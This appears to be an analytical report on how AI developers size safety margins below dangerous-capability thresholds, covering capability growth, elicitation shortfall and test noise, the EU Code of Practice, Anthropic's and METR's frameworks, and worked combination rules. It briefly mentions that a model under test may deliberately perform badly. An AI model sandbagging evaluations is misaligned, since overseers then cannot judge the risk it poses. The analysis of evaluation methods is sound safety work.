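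The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose an unacceptable risk without stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

Developers can check whether a model is below a threshold in several ways. The easiest is to compare it with an older model they have already judged safe. If the new model scores lower on biology tests, it is probably no more dangerous. Developers can also test for one ability that attackers usually lack, such as laboratory skill. The most direct method is to give novices a harmless task that resembles the steps of an attack and measure how much better they do with the model's help.

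A developer can treat a model as safe if its measured capability is far enough below the threshold, just as an engineer can treat a beam as safe if its load is far enough below its resistance. The margin must cover the ways the measurement may understate what the model can do, now or later.

### Three sources of error

The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

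Suppose a developer finds that its model solves two-hour challenges half of the time. The model appears to be at a quarter of the threshold, but it may be closer for three reasons:

- Growth raises the model's capability after the test. The developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power for each answer. Capability also rises between tests while the model is still in training.
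- Elicitation shortfall is the gap between the capability that the test brings out and the capability that the model has. Testers may write poor prompts or allow too few attempts. The model may also refuse to help with a dangerous task, or deliberately perform badly.
- Measurement noise arises because a test has a limited number of tasks and attempts. The same model would get a different score if the developer repeated the test or chose other tasks.

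Growth and elicitation shortfall put the true capability above the measured one. Noise can act in either direction.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. In July 2025 the EU published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as one way for these companies to meet their duties. The chairs of its working groups included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also comply in other ways, and the European Commission can begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

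A company that signs the Code of Practice must define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". This margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

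- the sources of the risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment";
- the assessments of the risk, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- the effectiveness of the safeguards, which someone might get around or switch off.

This list includes both growth and elicitation shortfall. It does not name measurement noise, but that is one of the uncertainties of an assessment. The effectiveness of safeguards is separate because it does not change how capable the model is.

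The Code of Practice does not prescribe the size of the margin. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and developers choose the units and the level of protection, whereas EN 1990 gives engineers a target failure probability and recommended partial factors. Before releasing a model, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their decision, describes the margins and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

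The amount of growth the margin must cover depends on the time until the next assessment. A company must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities have not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as at least as safe as a model already assessed. A material change, such as further training or access to new tools, requires an earlier update. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. It must also estimate when its models will pass the next tier of risk, and may give the estimate as a probability distribution.

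For elicitation, the Code of Practice tries to reduce the shortfall itself. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires testers to use methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. These methods include better prompts, more training, extra tools and more computing power for each answer.

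### Anthropic's buffer of 2023

The earliest developer policy, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave numbers for its margins (Anthropic, 2023). It measured growth in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training techniques. A company can therefore increase effective compute by using more computers or better methods.

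Anthropic committed to testing its models each time effective compute had grown by a factor of four, including during training. It also aimed to design the tests with a sixfold buffer, so that a model would fail them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

In the worst case, a model narrowly passes one test, then fails the next after its effective compute has grown fourfold. Reaching the danger threshold would still take 6/4, or 1.5, times as much effective compute, so the company has some room to finish the tests before it must stop training.

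How long this takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a ninefold increase a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, the fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts about 2.2 months.

The 2023 policy had a separate allowance for elicitation. A model counted as dangerous if techniques such as additional training, better prompts and access to tools could make it dangerous for less than 1% of the cost of training it. Anthropic also planned to repeat the tests every three months, since these techniques improve even when the model stays the same.

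The test for autonomous abilities was strict for the same reason. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected developers could easily improve a 10% success rate. The model reached the warning level if it passed at least half the tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours.

Anthropic also expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw a model already in use that proved more capable than the tests had shown. It relied on the buffer, too, to cover models tested partway through training, which may perform worse than the finished version. The policy did not divide the factor of six among the buffer's purposes. In the worst case, growth between tests uses up a factor of four, leaving only 1.5 for everything else.

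### What replaced the buffer

The buffer proved difficult to apply. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that the tests in one area of risk were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. The company could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the danger was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

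In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy dropped both the factor of six and the 1% allowance. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed. The new version required testers to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It also required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

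This change kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. The shorter schedule had forced teams to test so often that they tested less well. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the same fourfold and six-month triggers as of November 2025.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models, their safeguards and the overall risk. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy describes thresholds in words and sets no numerical buffer. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under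 control. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the rewrite removed the company's commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing safeguards.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the developer will run tests, and seven commit the developer to bringing out a model's full capability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework among those in force in November 2025. The institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

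METR's template suggests lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, which is twice as often as under the fourfold interval. It leaves a blank space for developers to justify the points they choose.

### How fast capabilities grow

The best-known measure of growth in AI capability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, which requires success in 80% of attempts.

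The table converts these rates into the growth that a margin would have to cover between two of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |

For the model that solves two-hour challenges, whether the margin is large enough depends on which trend is used. Its horizon has to double twice to reach the eight-hour threshold, which takes about 13 months at the slowest rate and about six at the fastest. At the fastest rate, the model could reach the threshold just before the next report.

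This assumes that hacking ability grows steadily and at the same rate as METR's time horizon, which is measured mostly on software tasks. But a new model release may bring several months of progress at once, in which case the average rate is a poor guide to the next increase.

### How much the tests miss

A simple form of elicitation is to give the model several attempts. If it solves a task in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer can use all the attempts. In some of the weapons-related results that the Future of Life Institute reviewed, a task already counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

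Testers do not always use such methods. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year omitted best-of-N, which keeps the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a substantial shortfall to be low and began tracking such gaps.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) reviews published techniques for improving a finished model and estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Anthropic's buffer is measured in the same unit. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. The additional training they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

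A fivefold gain would use up most of a sixfold buffer, and far more than the factor of 1.5 left over after a fourfold interval. The elicitation shortfall is smaller than the total gain, however, because it includes only techniques that the testers leave out. The study also relied on published benchmark results for older models, not on new experiments or tests of dangerous abilities. In addition, attackers may use techniques on a stolen model that nobody had invented when the developer tested it a year earlier.

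### How noisy the measurements are

The 2023 test for autonomous abilities shows how much chance can affect a result. Anthropic listed five example tasks, so a model reached the warning level by passing at least three. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at every task, and the attempts are independent. It then has a 65% chance of passing any given task within ten attempts, and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five.

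| Success rate in one attempt | Chance of passing a task | Chance of reaching the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |

The test would therefore miss the stronger model about one time in four and flag the weaker one about one time in three. More tasks would reduce this error, but long tasks are expensive to create and run.

METR's measurements of recent models are also very uncertain. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimating a time horizon of at least 16 hours with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 3.4 times 16 hours, or 1.8 doublings. That is five to seven and a half months of growth at the rates found by the UK institute and by METR for the period since 2024. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current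 tasks, so the interval itself is uncertain.

Repeating a test does not remove errors in the method. In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals about a month of growth at the faster rate, and the correction shifted the results for several models in the same direction.

Some thresholds have no score that a developer could put an interval around. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

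### The missing combination rule

The evidence on the three allowances comes in different units. Time horizons measure growth and noise in hours, whereas the study of elicitation expresses gains as multiples of training compute. A developer would have to convert the allowances to a common scale before calculating a total, and the conversion may differ between hacking and biology.

There appears to be no published rule for combining the three allowances. The Code of Practice lists the uncertainties that a margin must cover, but its commitments do not explain how to combine them. Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies contain no such rule either, and margins are not among the nine common elements METR uses to compare developers' policies. The summary of METR's template calls for margins "based on uncertainty levels" but gives no formula. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves whether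 to add the allowances in full or use a smaller total.

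## Whether AI allowances should be added in full or combined

An AI developer could argue that fast growth, a large elicitation shortfall and an unlucky test score, like extremes of wind, snow and floor load, seldom occur together. It could then leave a margin below a capability threshold that is smaller than the sum of the three allowances. No published source appears to argue for or against this, so the analysis below is original. It applies the structural reasoning to the three allowances, and several of its numbers are assumptions.

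The case for a smaller total depends on six premises:

- Each allowance covers an extreme value of its error, not a typical one.
- The errors peak at different times.
- The errors are independent.
- The errors add up on one scale.
- The developer knows how each error is distributed.
- The developer has a target for how often the true capability may pass the threshold unnoticed.

For wind and an office load, all six hold at least approximately.

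### Extreme and expected values

The characteristic value of an office load is about three times its median, so an engineer who multiplies it by the combination factor ψ0 = 0.7 still designs for an unusually full floor. The same reduction would be dangerous for a load already set at its ordinary value. EN 1990 has no ψ0 for the beam's own weight, which acts at roughly its mean value all the time.

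Much of the allowance for growth is an ordinary value rather than an extreme. If capability doubles every four months on average, it grows by 1.5 doublings between two assessments six months apart, and half the time it grows by more. The fourfold interval in Anthropic's 2023 policy was also an ordinary value, because it was the amount of growth that triggered the next test, and a large training run would pass through it several times. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) describes Anthropic's later forecasts as informal predictions of whether a model is likely to cross a threshold before the next round of testing, so they concern the middle of the distribution rather than its tail.

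The allowance for elicitation shortfall has the same problem. METR's template suggests that developers might base it on historical precedent. If they use the average of past shortfalls, the allowance is already a typical value, and reducing it would leave a margin that is too small most of the time.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers developers two ways to compare a model with a threshold for uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's performance on a dangerous task. They can check that the mean uplift is below the threshold, or that the upper end of its confidence interval is. Only the second check includes an allowance that could be reduced, which is the distance between the mean and the upper end.

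The developer therefore must split each allowance into an expected part and a spread above it. The expected parts add in full, as the known bias of a thickness gauge would. Measurement noise has no expected part if the test is as likely to score the model too high as too low.

### Timing

Structural engineers can use low combination factors mainly because loads vary over time. In the Annex C example, the combination factor ψ0 fell from 0.68 to 0.41 when the slower load changed every year instead of keeping one value for 50 years.

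The AI errors last or grow until the next test, instead of coming and going in this way. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 January and again on 1 July, and its capability grows by 0.75 doublings by April and 1.5 by the end of June. If the testers missed 1 doubling of capability in January, the model has that extra capability until July. If chance made the January score half a doubling too low, the developer relies on the low score for the whole six months. The total error is therefore largest on the last day, when growth peaks and the other two errors are still present.

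The shortfall may even grow during the interval. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people outside the company keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities, often soon after a release, so abilities that nobody could reach at launch may become accessible months later. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for this or treating the results as valid only for a limited time.

A new test replaces the old score, much as a load changes from one basic period to the next, but any error in the new score lasts until the following test. Each test also adds another chance of a low score. If each test has a 5% chance of a score that is too low by more than its allowance, there is a 19% chance that this happens at least once in four tests. The next test will probably catch the mistake, but the model may have been in use for six months by then.

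The three errors thus resemble the fixed errors in the weight of the old office floor. Only the reduction for independence remains.

### Independence

One new technique can make both errors, growth and elicitation shortfall, large in the same six months, just as one storm brings both wind and waves. Suppose that in March someone finds a prompting method that helps models check their own work. The developer builds the method into the next round of training, which adds to growth. Attackers also use it on the model already on sale, which the developer tested in January without it, and this adds to the shortfall.

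The developer can also easily count such a discovery twice. A trend in measured time horizons reflects any improvement in the testers' methods, so the growth allowance already covers some future techniques. If the shortfall allowance covers them too, adding the two in full makes the margin too large. The developer can avoid this by using the shortfall allowance only for techniques that exist on the day of the test and the growth allowance for those that appear later. Even then, a period of rapid discovery may follow a test that missed a lot.

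The tests themselves create another link. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing as a search for the highest level of danger that a model can reach. In their model, tests can miss an ability but cannot detect one that is absent, so the result is a lower bound. How far it falls short depends on how thoroughly the tests cover each level, which they express as a rate r. If r is constant, the probability that the result is more than x below the true level is

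exp(−r × x)

and the average shortfall is 1/r.

Suppose capability is measured in doublings of task length and r is 1, so the average shortfall is 1 doubling. The developer built its tests for the present model, and they cover higher capability levels less well. The table gives the average shortfall after the model's capability has grown by two doublings.

| Coverage of the higher levels (r) | Average shortfall before growth | Average shortfall after growth |
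|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as before) | 1.0 doublings | 1.0 doublings |
| 0.25 | 1.0 doublings | 2.2 doublings |
| 0 (no harder tests) | 1.0 doublings | 3.0 doublings |

In the last row, the capability has doubled twice but the average test result has not changed. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators must keep recalibrating their tests as models improve, or accept a growing bias and longer delays in detecting that a model has crossed a threshold. They also name competition between developers as a cause of poor testing. Competition speeds up growth too, so it is another common cause of both.

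Growth can also increase the noise. The Frontier Model Forum warns about saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score almost perfectly. Suppose a test has 20 tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours, and the odds of solving a task double whenever the model's time horizon doubles.

| True time horizon | Average number of tasks solved | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of solving all 20 |
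|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 | 0.65 doublings | almost 0% |
| 32 hours | 16 | 0.8 doublings | 1% |
| 128 hours | 18.8 | 1.4 doublings | 30% |

On the same test, the estimate for the strongest model is about twice as uncertain as the estimate for the weakest. If a model solves all 20 tasks, the test sets no upper limit on its time horizon. Fast growth therefore makes a large noise error more likely unless the developer adds longer tasks.

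Part of the noise is still independent of the other errors. When a test is far from saturated, luck in the choice of tasks is unrelated to how fast the next model improves or how well the testers wrote their prompts.

### A common scale

Bending moments from wind and people add directly in kilonewton-metres, whereas gains in AI capability are more likely to multiply. If growth doubles the length of task a model can complete and better prompts double it again, the model can complete tasks four times as long. Gains measured in doublings can be added, so these two gains total 2 doublings.

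This works only if a technique adds the same number of doublings to every model's time horizon. A tool that keeps a list of unfinished steps might double the time horizon of a model that loses track of its work, but do nothing for a stronger model that plans well without it.

Different units are another obstacle. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was in effective compute. At the ninefold yearly increase that its current policy uses as an example, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months. In that time, the time horizon would double about 2.4 times if it doubles every four months. This conversion assumes that effective compute and the time horizon keep pace with each other, and that the same relation holds for hacking and biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls even plain training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, although it is easy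 to measure.

The companies' thresholds also differ. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's describe what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm that people could expect from it (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

A margin measured in doublings of task length has a clear meaning when the threshold is eight-hour tasks, but not when the threshold is based on harm. Anterola and colleagues translate capability into harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a success causes. Doubling task length need not double any of these three factors. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

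### Distributions and targets

Meteorologists have recorded wind and snow for decades, but the records of AI capability cover only a few years, and the estimated doubling time depends on the start date chosen for the trend. Elicitation shortfall is even harder to estimate, because testers discover it only when someone gets more out of the model than they did. Any record of it therefore leaves out the shortfalls nobody has found.

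*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 166 experts. Participants generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty and that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also reports a lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of change.

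Calculations from published models need the same caution. Anterola and colleagues say the success probabilities and attack volumes in their cyber model are their own illustrative estimates. They also neglect correlation between the stages of an attack, much as a developer would by treating the three allowances as independent.

AI developers also lack a reliability target. EN 1990 gives engineers a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, and a developer would need a similar figure for the chance that a model passes a threshold before the next test. The nearest examples concern harm. METR's template cites another framework's tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Laws in California and New York, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to death or serious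 injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, but this definition sets no acceptable probability.

Numbers for safeguards are also scarce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Amazon's framework 0% on quantitative containment thresholds because the framework describes them only in words.

### A worked example

If m is the expected part of an allowance, s its spread and ρ the correlation between each pair of errors, the general formula for combining errors gives a total margin of

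m_growth + m_shortfall + √(s_growth² + s_shortfall² + s_noise² + 2ρ × (s_growth s_shortfall + s_growth s_noise + s_shortfall s_noise))

Root-sum-square is the case ρ = 0, and full addition the case ρ = 1.

The table gives one set of values for a developer that tests a model every six months. The unit is doublings of task length.

| Error | Expected part | Spread | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
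| Growth | 1.5 | 0.75 | Six months at one doubling every four months; the spread is assumed |
| Elicitation shortfall | 1.0 | 1.0 | Both assumed |
| Measurement noise | 0 | 1.8 | Upper end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview |

Expected growth is close to the UK AI Security Institute's trend, and adding the spread gives slightly more than METR's fastest trend. The example also assumes that each error is normally distributed and that each spread reaches its 95th percentile.

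The next table gives the total margin under different rules. Its last column shows the longest time horizon that the developer could measure, given that margin, and still treat the model as below METR's example threshold of eight-hour hacking challenges.

| Rule | Margin in doublings | Margin as a factor | Longest acceptable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected parts only | 2.5 | 6 | 85 minutes |
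| Root-sum-square of the spreads | 4.7 | 26 | 19 minutes |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.45 | 44 | 11 minutes |
| Full addition | 6.05 | 66 | 7 minutes |

A model that solves two-hour challenges fails under every rule, because its expected growth and shortfall alone would take it past eight hours before the next test. Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023, about 2.4 doublings, would not quite cover them in this example either, although Anthropic tested every three months and had a separate allowance for elicitation.

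Full addition gives an allowance 1.36 doublings larger than root-sum-square does. At one doubling every four months, the developer would introduce safeguards about five and a half months earlier under full addition.

The last column probably makes the rules look stricter than they would be in practice, because the noise figure comes from a model at the edge of METR's set of tasks. A model that can handle only short tasks should be easier to measure.

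A developer would make a serious mistake by applying root-sum-square to the whole allowances without first separating out the expected parts. The three allowances of 2.25, 2.0 and 1.8 doublings would combine to a margin of 3.5 doublings, which the true capability would have a 22% chance of exceeding even if the errors were independent.

The next table gives that chance for the two correct versions, depending on how strongly the errors are really correlated.

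| True correlation | Root-sum-square (4.7 doublings) | Full addition (6.05 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 15% | 5% |

The chance of exceeding either margin also depends on the shape of the distributions. If the shortfall follows an exponential distribution, as in the model of Bova and colleagues, and still averages 1 doubling, its 95th percentile is 3 doublings instead of 2. The chance of exceeding the root-sum-square margin then rises from 5% to 8%, and the chance of exceeding the full-addition margin rises from 0.4% to 2%.

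Neither rule allows for a rare breakthrough. Suppose there is also a 4% chance that someone finds a technique worth three extra doublings. Because that chance is below 5%, the breakthrough's 95th-percentile allowance is zero, like that of the hidden defects in the old building, so neither margin changes. If the other errors are normal and independent, the chance of exceeding the margin rises to 8% for root-sum-square and 1.7% for full addition.

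The choice of target affects the margin about as much as the choice of rule. With independent errors, a 5% target needs a margin of 4.7 doublings, a 1% target 5.6 and a 0.1% target 6.6. Adding the 95th percentiles in full leaves a 0.4% chance of exceedance, about what the Eurocodes allow for a leading load, but this match is a coincidence of the numbers in the example.

Better testing can reduce the total allowance more than a more lenient combination rule can. If the developer tested every three months and halved the noise, adding the allowances in full would give a total of only 4.0 doublings, less than the root-sum-square total without these improvements. This assumes that the shorter interval halves both the expected growth and its spread, and that the teams can test as thoroughly in half the time, which Anthropic found difficult.

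### The case for full addition

Adding the allowances in full protects the developer against unmeasured dependence between errors. The links described above mostly make errors large at the same time, so assuming independence is optimistic.

The two possible mistakes also have unequal consequences. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test gave a warning too early, the company had to pause training, analyse the result and write new tests. If a model had already passed the next danger level during training, the company had to lock down access to it at once and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete it. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company had to stop offering it to new customers.

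The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that developers may prefer to examine too many models in depth, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This argument is weaker for margins, because a margin that is too wide can delay a product or require expensive security, either of which costs far more than a test.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* recommends that developers set thresholds "at highly conservative levels", partly because of the uncertainty of risk estimates and the limits of elicitation. It suggests, for example, a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for models that anyone can download. It does not discuss whether the allowances for each reason should be added in full.

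Full addition also gives developers less room to choose a convenient answer. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues worried that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. A rule that depends on the correlation gives the developer one more number to estimate, and an outside reviewer would struggle to show that the correlation was 0.6 rather than 0.2. Full addition only narrows the problem, because the developer would still choose the expected parts and the spreads.

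There is some evidence that a wide margin can make up for a mistake. In a comment on the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Responsible Scaling Policy), a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it past them. Such a model would have passed under any of the rules in the example, so this case doesn't help choose between them.

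### The case for a smaller total

The measures a threshold triggers are expensive. Before building a model that reaches the eight-hour threshold, METR's example developer must be able to keep most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor how people use it. If the allowances were added in full, the developer would need all these measures for a model it had measured at eight minutes, even though most such models would not yet pose the danger the measures guard against.

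Repeated false alarms may also lead developers to abandon the margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a buffer of more than six as a fault to correct, and required new tests before training could continue. Competition adds to the pressure. A company with strict triggers loses time to one with weaker triggers, and Anterola and colleagues expect the stricter company to relax its triggers. They propose a common minimum for all companies. Direct evidence that developers ignore oversized margins is lacking, and Anthropic did not give the size of its numerical buffer as the reason for dropping it.

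Full addition also penalises developers who list their sources of error in detail, since they could get a smaller margin by listing fewer. Suppose a developer splits the noise of 1.8 doublings into two independent sources, the choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt, each with a spread of 1.27 doublings. Their root-sum-square is still 1.8, but their full sum is 2.55. The total margin would rise from 6.05 to 6.8 doublings, or from 66-fold to 111-fold, although the model and the test are the same.

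A mixed rule fits the evidence better than either extreme. The developer adds the spreads of growth and shortfall in full, because one discovery can increase both, and combines their sum with the noise by root-sum-square. In the example, this gives

1.5 + 1.0 + √((0.75 + 1.0)² + 1.8²) = 5.0 doublings

or a factor of 32. The chance of exceeding this margin is 5% if growth and shortfall are perfectly correlated, and lower if they are not, as long as the noise is independent of both. That condition is reasonable when the test contains plenty of tasks that the model fails. On a saturated test, growth increases the noise and hides itself at the same time, so the developer should add all three spreads in full until harder tasks are available.
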